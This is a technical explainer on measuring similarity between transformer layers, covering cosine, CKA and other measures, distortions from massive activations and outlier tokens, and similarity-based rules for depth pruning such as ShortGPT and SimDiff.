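# Using layer similarity to decide where a model can be compressed or analysed jointly

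## What it means for two layers to be alike

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or part of one) using a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, with the same design. Each layer receives a vector for every token and outputs a changed version of it. In trained models the change is often small, and a layer's input and output vectors can point in almost the same direction, especially in deeper layers. Engineers and researchers use this similarity to decide where a model can be compressed and where its layers can be analysed jointly.

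One decision is where to cut computation. Each layer uses time and memory on every token, so engineers look for layers that a model can do without. Depth pruning permanently removes such layers from a trained model. To choose them, engineers run sample text, called calibration data, through the model and score each layer. They often check the result by measuring perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of a draw among ten equally likely tokens. After the cut, engineers may briefly train the shortened model to repair it, which they call healing.

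The other decision is which layers can share one analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a probe as a classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as its sentiment, from a model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features and try to interpret each one. Both tools are trained on activations from a single layer, so reusing one at the next layer, or at the next five, would save much of the computation needed to train and run the others.

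The literature calls layers "alike" in at least four senses, and because of how a layer changes its input, two layers can be alike in one sense and unlike in another. A single finding that two layers are alike is therefore not enough to decide both whether to compress them and whether to analyse them jointly.

### The layer and the residual stream

Most current language models follow what engineers call the pre-norm design, according to *DepthBench* (2026), a study of how the connections between layers affect the use of depth. Write x(l) for a token's vector as it enters layer l. The layer first rescales a copy of x(l) to a standard size. Its attention part then gathers information from other tokens and adds the result to x(l). Its feed-forward part, the MLP, does the same rescaling and adding but works on each token separately. The net effect is

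x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

where f differs from layer to layer. The added vector f(x(l)) is the layer's write. As Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) note in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, anyone can recover it by subtraction, as x(l+1) − x(l).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Layers read from it and add to it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. At any depth, the stream is the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

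Neighbouring states therefore share all their terms but one, whatever the layers do. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) treats the writes as independent random vectors of length 1, so the sum of L of them has a length of about √L. If the next write is at right angles to that sum, the cosine similarity between the states before and after it (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle) is √(L/(L+1)). That is 0.71 after one earlier write, 0.95 after ten and 0.98 after thirty. The deep layers in this model look like near-copies of their neighbours even though every layer adds an equally large and entirely new vector.

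Real models are less tidy. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grows faster than the writes do, so that the size of a write relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the model and recovers only in the last few layers. Training could in principle offset this by giving late layers larger weights, but most developers train with weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats the growth of the stream as the structural cause of weak late layers. Srivastava and Kanan (2026) disagree with the usual diagnosis: in *LayerRoPE* they examined 16 pretrained models from nine families and concluded that the growth reflects a learned signal of position in depth. Whoever is right about that, a high cosine between neighbours is the default in this architecture and means little without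 a baseline. (Some newer designs split the stream into several parallel ones, and the simple formula above does not describe those as it stands.)

### Four senses of "alike"

The four senses are these.

- Similar states: x(l) and x(l+1) point in nearly the same direction, which angular distance measures, or arrange a set of inputs in the same pattern, which centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures.
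- A small write: f(x(l)) is short compared with x(l).
- A dispensable layer: the model's output hardly changes when someone removes the layer or puts another layer in its place.
- A shared readout: one fixed tool, such as a probe, gives correct answers at both depths.

A small write guarantees that the states before and after it have similar directions, since a write a tenth as long as the stream can turn it by at most about six degrees. Similar directions don't guarantee a small write, and nearly every other inference from one kind of similarity to another also fails.

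Suppose the stream holds only three numbers. The sign of the first gives the language of the text, positive for English and negative for French. The sign of the second determines the model's answer, positive for yes and negative for no. Later layers use only these two signs, not the third number. The state entering a layer is (10, −0.1, 0), and that layer could be any of the following three.

| Layer and its write | Cosine, before and after | Write relative to stream | Effect of removal | Fixed readouts |
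|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0, 0.2, 0) | 0.9998 | 2% | The answer flips from yes to no | A language probe agrees at both depths; an answer probe does not |
| B: (0, 0, 10) | 0.71 | 100% | None | Both probes agree at both depths |
| C: (10, −0.1, 0) | 1 | 100% | None | Both probes agree, but an alarm that fires when the first number passes 15 goes off only after the layer |

Layer A barely changes the residual stream, but the answer depends on that change. Layer B rotates the stream by 45 degrees without affecting the answer. Layer C doubles the stream's length without changing its direction, which is enough to disrupt a monitor with a fixed threshold.

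Layer A has counterparts in real models. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, report that layer 16 of the open model OLMo barely changes the direction of its input, yet removing it cuts accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. They also prove that such a layer can exist no matter how small the change is required to be. Their construction requires later layers that amplify the small change, which they call a snowball effect. It also requires some dimensions that do not affect the prediction, where other layers can make large changes and look important, as layer B does. The theorem shows only that such layers are possible, so the OLMo result is the better reason to worry.

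The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B are a milder example. Their writes are relatively small, and skipping one has little effect on what the layers after it compute. But Csordás and colleagues found, on a handful of grade-school maths problems, that skipping a late layer affected the model's output about as much as skipping an early one.

*Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that take both images and text, works out when similar states are enough to give similar predictions. It separates geometric redundancy, meaning a small average cosine distance between two states, from functional redundancy, meaning that the best possible prediction of some task outcome is nearly the same from either state. If the average cosine distance is below ε/2, the mean squared difference between the two predictions is less than 2(α² + β²)ε, where α and β cap how fast the best prediction,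 given both states, can change as either one moves. The guarantee is weak when these constants are large, as they are with layer A, where a shift of 0.2 reverses the answer. The theorem is also limited as a guide to pruning, because it allows a different best predictor at each depth, whereas a model that has lost a layer must use later layers that learned to work with that layer in place.

Work on readouts also distinguishes having information from being able to use it. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to a state from a middle layer, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues explain that this can mislead because intermediate states may be organised quite differently from the states the output matrix normally receives. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate linear map and offset for each layer. When the correction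 works, the information was present at both depths in different formats, so a single shared readout would have failed where two separate ones worked. Even when one readout works at both depths, later layers may never use the property it detects. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore places a successful probe near the bottom of its scale of evidence about what a network computes.

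Published work often conflates these senses of "alike". *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels a group of layers "idle" because their adjacent states have cosine similarities above 95%, on the grounds that such layers add little new information. In the imaginary model of independent writes, every layer after the tenth would be labelled idle. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) infers in one sentence that high similarity means a small update, and that a small update means functional redundancy. Layer C is a counterexample to the first inference, and layer A to the second.

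Other papers are more careful. *SimDiff* (2026), a pruning method, scores the change in direction and the size of the write separately. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that redundancy depends on the calibration data and the pruning objective as well as the model. In the invented case, for example, someone who wanted only to identify the language of a text could discard layer A without loss.

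### Deleting layers from image networks

The idea that a deep network might contain spare layers is older than the transformer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers that use the same additive update. They deleted one block at a time from a trained network with 54 residual blocks, leaving the skip connection that carries the input past the deleted block. Accuracy hardly changed, except for a modest drop when they deleted one of the few blocks that shrink the image representation. When they deleted any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections, accuracy fell to chance. Deleting several residual blocks, or shuffling their order, made the error rise smoothly, and with ten blocks deleted it was still only around 20%.

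Veit and his co-authors explained this by multiplying out the additive formula. A signal can go through each block or around it, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ paths from input to output. Deleting a block removes half of these paths and leaves the rest intact. On this reading, a residual network resembles an ensemble of many shallower networks, and its accuracy falls gradually as members are removed.

In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) objected that the committee picture doesn't explain how a block can still work when its input has changed. They proposed that successive blocks refine one estimate of the same features, so a block whose predecessor is missing still receives an estimate it can improve, only a rougher one. If so, the early estimates should be right on average and their spread should shrink with depth. They checked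 this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network. The average error stayed close to zero in three of the network's four groups of blocks, while the last group tended to underestimate.

Neither picture fits a whole network. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) compared the length of the vector each block adds with the length of the block's input. In two of the four designs tested, the first few blocks added vectors up to twice as long as their input, and removing these blocks was catastrophic. Later blocks made small corrections that lowered the loss, and most of them could be removed one at a time with little harm. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) showed that the implicit committee is dominated by short paths at first and shifts towards longer ones during training.

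For language models, the most direct test of independence comes from Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*. Take two layers i and j, with j the later one, and write g for their writes. The quantity

g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

is the part of layer j's write that exists only because layer i wrote first. It is zero if the two layers merely sit in sequence. Kim and Lim measured it for adjacent layers in seven models of up to 7 billion parameters, and divided it by the length of layer j's actual write. The ratio was between 0.30 and 0.43 at the earliest checkpoint of each model and between 0.52 and 0.80 at the end of training. They extended the definition to longer runs of layers, isolating what appears only when every layer in the run is present. For runs of six, the ratio rose from below 0.1 to between 0.37 and 1.40. (It is a ratio of lengths and can exceed 1, so it does not give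 the share of a write that depends on earlier layers.) Subtracting this joint component from the stream damaged perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of equal length, for every model and every run length they tried.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that layers work almost independently, at least for neighbouring layers in models of this size. Similarity can still be useful, because across the seven models, pairs of layers with more similar states tended to show weaker joint computation, which is roughly what someone pruning a model would want. But when Kim and Lim used each of the two measures to choose blocks to remove, the choices often matched in the Pythia models and differed in Amber.

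## Measuring which layers are alike

The choice of measure matters, as Kim and Lim's results for Amber showed. So do the earlier choices of which text to run through the model and which tokens to keep. If the tokens are chosen badly, a single one can make twenty layers look identical.

### From text to a matrix

To compare a model's layers, an analyst runs the model on a body of text, stores the residual stream at every depth for chosen token positions, and scores how similar each pair of depths is. A model with 32 layers has 33 depths, counting the initial embeddings, so the scores fill a 33-by-33 grid. Researchers usually draw this grid as a heatmap, where consecutive layers that are similar appear as a bright square on the diagonal.

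Studies differ in which tokens they use. Yang, Rao and Chandra (2026), in *HAWK*, compared layers as part of a method for speeding up models that take both images and text. They ran each model on 48 conversations and kept every text position, which gave between 6,438 and 11,193 vectors per model. They left out image positions because an image produces hundreds of nearly identical vectors, which would have dominated the comparison. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, kept only the state at the last token of each of 10,000 WikiText prompts. In a model that reads from left to right, only that position has access to the whole text. A third option is to average the states of all the tokens in a text.

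Which tokens to compare should depend on what the comparison is for. A pruned model has to process every token, so the comparison should include all of them. If a probe will only read last tokens, the comparison should use only those.

Two details of how hidden states are stored cause mistakes. In the widely used Hugging Face library, the list of stored states starts with the embeddings, so the output of block l is at position l + 1, as Yang and colleagues point out. Many models also normalise the stream once more after the last layer, and the stored final state often includes that step. This normalisation may be why a last layer looks unlike all the others, and Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots because of it.

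### The measures and what they leave out

The simplest measure compares the direction of a token's state at two depths, l and m, and averages over tokens:

cos(l, m) = average of x(l)·x(m) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(m)‖)

Angular distance and Block Influence are both functions of this number:

angular distance(l, m) = arccos(cos(l, m)) / π

Block Influence(l) = 1 − cos(l, l+1)

Angular distance is 0 for states that point the same way, 0.5 for states at right angles and 1 for states that point in opposite directions. For a single token, cosine similarity and angular distance rank layers identically, but averaging cosines over many tokens can produce a slightly different ranking from averaging angles.

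All three measures change when a layer rotates its input, but not when it changes only the input's length. Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, list cosine similarity among the measures that rotation doesn't affect, but that is true only if the same rotation is applied to both layers.

A high cosine between layers can also come from a component that all tokens share. Schulte and Rügamer measured the cosine between the last-token states of different prompts at the same depth and found about 0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but about 0.8 in Pythia 6.9B. In Pythia, then, the states of unrelated texts have a large component in common. If neighbouring layers carry the same component, the cosine between them partly measures that component. Subtracting the average state at each depth, as Dorszewski and colleagues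 did, removes it.

CKA takes a different approach and compares whole sets of inputs. Let X and Y hold the states of the same n tokens at two depths, one row per token, after subtraction of each column's average. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define linear CKA as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. An equivalent recipe is easier to picture. For each depth, make an n-by-n table of the dot products between tokens. Then treat each table as one long list of numbers and take the cosine between the two lists. CKA is high when the tokens that lie close together at one depth also lie close together at the other.

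CKA therefore doesn't depend on the directions themselves. Its value stays the same if one layer rotates all its states, multiplies them all by the same factor, or adds the same vector to each. If layer B from the three-number example added its large write to every token alike, its CKA would be exactly 1 and its cosine 0.71. This matters for tools shared between layers, because if the stream rotated between two layers, a probe trained on the first would fail on the second even though their CKA would be 1.

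In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) sort the possible changes to a representation into six groups, from reordering coordinates to arbitrary affine maps. They argue that a measure should be unaffected by exactly those changes that do not matter for its purpose. Someone who only wants to know whether information has survived might choose a measure that is unaffected by any invertible linear map. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that any such measure gives all full-rank representations the same score once there are at least as many dimensions as examples. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, such a measure could not tell full-rank representations apart using a sample of 4,000 tokens.

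Two further measures serve mainly as cross-checks. Mutual nearest neighbours is the average share of an input's k closest other inputs that are the same at both depths being compared. Dorszewski and colleagues set k to 8. Procrustes distance is the squared distance that remains after rotating one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible.

| Measure | Unaffected by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
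| Cosine, angular distance, Block Influence | The length of each state | A long stream, or a component common to all tokens, makes layers look alike |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling, a constant added to every token | A few extreme tokens or one large component can decide the score |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Any change that preserves each input's nearest neighbours | Insensitive to the large-scale layout; depends on k |
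| Procrustes distance | Rotation; also scaling and constants, if the analyst normalises first | Large components still count most |

### How a longer stream hides a layer's work

Angular distance and Block Influence depend on the length of the state as well as on what is written to it. If a write of length 0.3 is added at right angles to a state of length 1, the new state has length √(1 + 0.09), so the cosine between old and new is 1/√1.09, or 0.958. The angle is 16.7 degrees, which gives an angular distance of 0.093. If the same write is added to a state twice as long, its length relative to the state is only 0.15, the cosine rises to 0.989, and the angular distance falls to 0.047. Block Influence drops even more, from 0.042 to 0.011, because for small writes it shrinks with the square of their relative length.

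CKA doesn't avoid this problem. If states and writes vary independently of each other over equally many dimensions, and the write has relative length r, the CKA between the states before and after the write is about 1/√(1 + r⁴). This is 0.996 for the first case and 0.9997 for the second, both even closer to 1 than the cosine.

The effect matters because residual streams grow in real models, not only in Llama 3.1 70B. Schulte and Rügamer found that the average length of last-token states rises through the hidden layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. A ranking by angular distance or Block Influence will therefore tend to select deep layers for removal first, even if they write as much to the stream as early layers do.

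Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, so a write that is small relative to the stream is also a small part of what later layers receive. The cosine correctly reflects this small size, but it doesn't measure whether the write matters to the answer, and layer A's write flipped the answer even though it was only 2% of the stream.

Comparing the measured cosine with that of a random write helps to separate the effect of length from that of direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost exactly at right angles to any given state x. A random write with the same length as the real write w would therefore produce a cosine of about ‖x‖/√(‖x‖² + ‖w‖²). If the measured cosine equals this value, it contains no information beyond the two lengths. A lower cosine means that the layer erases part of the stream, and a higher one means that it reinforces what is already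 there.

### What the matrices look like

Llama-type models usually show one large block of similar layers. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, computed CKA between the layers of Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. In all three, the middle layers were similar to one another, while the first two layers and the last one were less similar to the rest. They concluded that the outer layers do relatively independent work and exempted them from merging. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) used CKA to compare how layers arrange the directions that represent vocabulary items. By that measure, Llama 3.1 8B has largely completed its first transition by layer 4 and keeps its middle arrangement until the final layers. The boundaries were less clear in two Qwen models, so the researchers had to follow the trend across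 several measures.

Other models have sharper breaks. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images and text, Yang and colleagues found a CKA of only 0.10 between blocks 2 and 3 (counting from 0), and at least 0.95 between every adjacent pair from block 3 to block 26. Their search always divides a model into three regions, so finding three in each of their models is not evidence that three exist. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the middle region has only two layers.

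Speech models tend to have two blocks of similar layers. Dorszewski and colleagues studied the base and large versions of wav2vec2 and wavLM, which have 12 and 24 layers respectively, after training them to recognise 35 single words. The first block covered two-thirds to three-quarters of the layers, and the second typically covered the last four or five. CKA and mutual nearest neighbours showed the blocks more clearly than cosine similarity did. Because these models were trained on a narrow task, models that transcribe continuous speech may not have the same blocks.

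A heatmap seems to depend more on the model than on the text. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's CKA matrix stays much the same across datasets, while different models have distinctive matrices even on the same data. So an analyst can't use one model's matrix for another. This stability doesn't show that the pattern reflects how the model divides its work, because a less interesting cause would produce a pattern just as stable.

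### A few inputs can draw the whole block

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) gives the clearest account of a misleading block, using CKA heatmaps of residual image classifiers of many widths and depths. In larger networks, the block appeared as a big bright square, usually in the later layers. Smaller networks also developed one when trained on less data, which suggests that the cause is high capacity relative to the amount of training data.

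Inside the square, most of the variance lay along one principal component. (The first principal component is the direction in which the states vary most, the second is the direction at right angles to it in which they vary next most, and so on.) This component barely changed from one layer to the next, and subtracting it from the states made the square nearly disappear.

CKA can behave like this because of how it weights components. Kornblith and colleagues show that it equals

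CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th component at one depth, uᵢ lists how strongly each input expresses that component, scaled to length 1, and μⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities at the other depth. If one component holds nearly all the variance at both depths, every other term vanishes and CKA reduces to ⟨u₁, v₁⟩², the agreement between the two leading components.

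Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, then looked for the inputs behind the leading component. A small group of images projected onto it orders of magnitude more strongly than the median image. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. Plain blue squares activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs. When they left the 10% most dominant images out of the comparison, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

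The block reflects a real similarity, since the layers inside it share their largest component. The 2020 paper found that some of these layers could be removed with little loss of accuracy. But the similarity came from a minority of the images, whereas a reader of the heatmap would naturally assume that it held for most of them.

The same thing can happen with a single input. Suppose one token's state is c times as long as the others at both depths. In each table of dot products, the token's product with itself grows with c², its products with other tokens grow only with c, and the other entries don't change. After centring, the c² part has a fixed pattern that depends only on which row the token occupies. As c increases, both tables approach this pattern up to scale, regardless of how the two layers represent the other tokens. Tables that are equal up to scale have a cosine of 1, so CKA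 tends to 1.

CKA can be high even when c is not very large. Suppose 1,000 tokens of length 1 point in random directions in 100 dimensions, drawn independently at the two depths. The depths have nothing in common, and CKA is about 0.09. If one token is ten times as long as the others at both depths, CKA rises to about 0.48. It reaches 0.97 at thirty times and 0.998 at a hundred times.

If the token is long at only one of the two depths, CKA falls to about 0.01 instead in this example. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They take two identical copies of a set of states and move some of the points in one copy increasingly far away. If they move a single point of average length, CKA approaches roughly √d/n, where n is the number of points and d is the effective number of dimensions they fill. They tested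 this on the last-layer states of 10,000 images and found that moving one image lowered CKA, but only over a large distance. Moving a whole class of images lowered it over a much shorter distance, even though they chose a direction in which one linear classifier still sorted over 90% of both copies correctly.

They also trained a small image classifier to keep its outputs while changing its CKA heatmap. The original network had an accuracy of 85.9%. A version in which all layers looked alike reached 85.5%, and one in which they looked as different as possible reached 85.4%. Other versions had heatmaps in the shape of a Christmas tree or a goblin, again with almost no loss of accuracy. Networks aren't ordinarily trained to produce a particular heatmap, but the result shows that a network's function can't be inferred from its CKA heatmap alone.

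### Language models have such a token

In most language models, the states of a few tokens have a handful of coordinates that are orders of magnitude larger than normal. Researchers call these values massive activations, and they usually occur at the first token in the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they develop in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward parts add them to the stream, the layers in between leave them almost unchanged, and one or a few late layers cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the thirty-first.

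With this token in the sample, CKA should behave as in the example. Layers where the token's activations are huge will score close to 1 with one another and close to 0 with the layers before and after, so the heatmap will have a large bright block in the middle and distinct layers at both ends. Ding, Zhu and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in the same model. The resemblance doesn't prove that massive activations produced their block, but anyone planning to merge layers because of such a block should first recompute the heatmap without the first token.

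Massive activations may also explain the break in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The break is at the fourth layer, and Sun and colleagues found that massive activations start to appear in the text-only Qwen2.5 7B in the feed-forward part of its fourth layer. Yang and colleagues had already removed the 32 coordinates with the highest variance, so if massive activations do cause the break, some of their effect remained after that removal.

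The same study found direct evidence in its smallest model, SmolVLM-256M. From block 11 onward, a single coordinate accounted for most of the variance, and the CKA between any two adjacent layers from there to block 28 was 1.000. Yang and colleagues found a boundary inside this stretch, between blocks 22 and 23, only after they removed the 32 coordinates.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, explain why the effect is so strong. They prove that one direction must account for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length, where M is the squared length of the first token's state and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. In a text of 500 tokens where the first token's state is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that is 99.95%. The six models they plotted, from Pythia 410M to Llama 3 8B, reached factors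 of 1,000 to 10,000. To test the cause, they deleted what the first feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. A measure of how evenly the states spread over different directions, which normally falls to 0.02 bits, then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits.

Researchers are still studying why the values arise. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger to one coordinate in the input to the feed-forward part that produces them. More importantly for measurement, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that once the values have appeared, the first token's state points in almost the same direction whatever the input. A block due to massive activations would therefore look the same on every dataset, so stability across datasets doesn't show whether a block comes from massive activations or from a real division of labour.

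How much this problem matters depends on which tokens are used. It has little effect on cosine similarity averaged over tokens, because the first token is only one of hundreds. A sample of last tokens usually excludes the first token. Averaging all the states in a text is riskier, because the first token's huge state enters every average. Its contribution is divided by the number of tokens, so it is larger in short texts than in long ones, and centring removes it only if all texts have the same length. Otherwise, the averaged states may differ mainly because of text length, and layers will look alike because they all reflect that difference.

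### Small components that CKA misses

CKA weights large components heavily, so it also misses differences that matter. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted the principal components of a layer in the language model BERT one at a time, smallest first. They counted the change as detectable once a measure put the damaged layer further from the original than the same layer in a BERT trained from a different random start.

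For the last layer, CKA reached that point only after 97% of the components had been removed. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment probe had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance reached the same point after about 85% had been removed, when the probe's accuracy was 70%. The paper concludes that CKA detects changes only in about the ten largest components.

The gap comes from CKA's formula, which weights each component by the product of its variances in the two layers. Suppose the layers share the same components, and one component has a hundredth of the leading component's variance in both. It then counts for a ten-thousandth as much as the leading component in CKA, but a hundredth as much in Procrustes distance.

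A change like layer A's, tiny and decisive, is therefore the kind that CKA is least likely to pick up. Procrustes distance did well across most of the later tests in the same paper, which compared each measure with differences in what the networks could do. On one set of models, though, no measure beat chance at predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data. (How well similarity predicts the damage from removing a layer is a separate matter, which needs experiments on removal.)

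### Checks to run

The first check is to drop the first token of every text and compute the matrix again, but this may not be enough. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that combine ordinary attention with a form that needs less computation. The tokens that drew unusual amounts of attention, which often carry massive activations, included full stops, commas, line breaks and words such as "the" and "of". The token with the largest activation also changed often from one layer to the next. A safer rule is to compute the length of every state and exclude any token whose state is more than, say, ten times the median length at any depth. The token must be excluded at all depths so that every comparison uses the same tokens.

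The next step is to subtract the first principal component at each depth, or to remove the few coordinates with the highest variance. Yang and colleagues chose their 32 coordinates once for the whole model to keep all layers comparable. If a block remains in the heatmap, its layers are similar beyond a single dominant direction. The layers in a block that disappears may still share something real, but the heatmap no longer supports the claim that they are alike in general.

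The standard CKA formula is biased upwards, especially on small samples. For two unrelated sets of states that spread evenly over d dimensions, it gives about d/(n + d) on n tokens. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.89 for 500 tokens, 0.29 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 100,000. Real states are concentrated in far fewer dimensions, which lowers this baseline. An analyst can measure it by shuffling the tokens at one of the two depths and computing CKA again. The 2020 paper by Nguyen and colleagues uses a corrected estimator whose value doesn't depend on batch size, and averages it over batches of 256.

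*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) gives a rough idea of how much data is enough. It compared vision models on increasing numbers of images and found that linear CKA was stable at 10,000, while a variant that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. Tokens from the same text resemble one another more than separate images do, so 10,000 tokens from a few dozen documents provide less information than 10,000 images. It also makes sense to repeat the measurement on the kind of text that the decision concerns, such as code for a coding model, even if the matrix will probably look much the same.

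Comparing a model with an untrained one of the same design shows how much layer similarity the architecture produces by itself. Davari and colleagues made a related comparison between three image networks, one trained normally, one trained on random labels and one untrained. The early layers had relatively high CKA across the three, although their filters looked nothing alike and were not equally useful to a probe. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations in two Pythia models emerged around training step 1,000, so a comparison with an untrained model will not reveal that a block of similar layers comes from them.

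It also helps to compare layers with two measures that fail in different ways, such as CKA and mutual nearest neighbours. High CKA with few shared neighbours suggests that a few large components agree while the finer arrangement differs. Low CKA with many shared neighbours can mean that only one of the layers has an outlier, but it can also be harmless. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two representations can rank all distances in the same order and still differ under CKA, only because one stretches large distances more than the other.

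A few outliers can distort neighbour-based scores that use dot products. When *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) displaced 2% of the points in a dataset, these scores changed sharply, because a very long vector has a large dot product with many other points and so becomes one of their nearest neighbours. Euclidean distance avoids this because it places a very long vector far from everything else. To reuse a probe or a monitor at another depth, one of the two measures should be cosine similarity, because neither CKA nor neighbour overlap detects a rotation of the stream.

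## Choosing which layers to remove or merge

After comparing a model's layers, an engineer still needs a rule for choosing which ones to remove. Early rules use the similarity scores for one layer, or one run of consecutive layers, at a time, while newer rules use the whole similarity matrix. The best rule depends on how many layers the engineer needs to remove and whether they will fine-tune the model afterwards to recover lost performance.

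### Removing one block

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-step procedure to remove a single run of consecutive layers.

1. Choose n, the number of layers to remove.
2. Run calibration text through the model. For every possible starting layer l, compute the angular distance between the state entering layer l and the state entering layer l + n, using the last token of each text.
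3. Find the l with the smallest distance. Delete layers l to l + n − 1 and feed the input of the first deleted layer straight into the layer after the block.
4. If necessary, heal the model.

If a block's output is close to its input, removing the block should leave the next layer with roughly the kind of input it was trained on.

They tried this on seven models with 32 to 80 layers, measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question. In Llama-2-70B, the largest model, accuracy stayed almost flat as they removed layers, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing when between 40% and 50% of the layers were gone. The fall came at about 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

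After healing, the loss on ordinary web text rose slowly and smoothly, with no jump where the MMLU score collapsed, up to at least 80% of layers removed in Llama-2-70B. So a healed model can predict text tolerably well and still do no better than guessing on MMLU. A flat MMLU score can also hide damage that shows up from the first cuts in the text loss and in grade-school maths. Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing smooths the loss curve but not the MMLU curve. Part of the reason may be that a multiple-choice score records only which option the model ranks first, so the model can lose most of its margin over the other options before the score changes.

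In nearly all of the seven models, the most similar blocks lay deep in the network, and blocks that included the last layer were among the least similar. This suggested the simpler rule of deleting the n layers just before the last one. Removing 32 layers from an 80-layer model would then mean deleting layers 48 to 79, counting from 1. Applying this rule doesn't require running the original model.

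Without healing, the simple rule made Llama-2-70B's accuracy drop quickly towards chance. With healing, it nearly matched the similarity-based rule on MMLU, a reading test and text loss. Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing mainly repairs the join between the layers on either side of the cut. In their comparison, measuring similarity helped much less when the model was healed.

### Ranking layers one at a time

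ShortGPT (Men et al., 2024), now the standard baseline, does not require the deleted layers to be consecutive. It computes the Block Influence of every layer in the intact model and deletes the layers with the lowest scores.

This rule's weakness is that it scores each layer as if all the others were staying. Deleting layer 24 changes the input to layer 25, but layer 25 keeps its old score. The ranking is also biased toward deep layers, because cosine similarity tends to be higher where the residual stream vectors are long, so the layers chosen individually are often consecutive anyway.

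Removing just two more layers can sharply reduce accuracy. *SimDiff* removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B without healing and measured average accuracy on eight tasks, where the full model scored 62.8%. Using ShortGPT's ranking to choose the layers gave 52.8% with six removed, 36.8% with eight and 39.2% with ten.

SimDiff's remedy is to add a second criterion, the size of the write:

importance = α · σ(size of write) + (1 − α) · (1 − cosine) / 2

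σ is a function that maps any size into a fixed range, and α sets the balance. Size can be the average squared length of the write, which gives most weight to rare large changes, or the average absolute change per coordinate. With either one, accuracy after removing eight layers was 49.0% instead of 36.8%. The absolute size may help because it counteracts the cosine's bias towards deleting deep layers.

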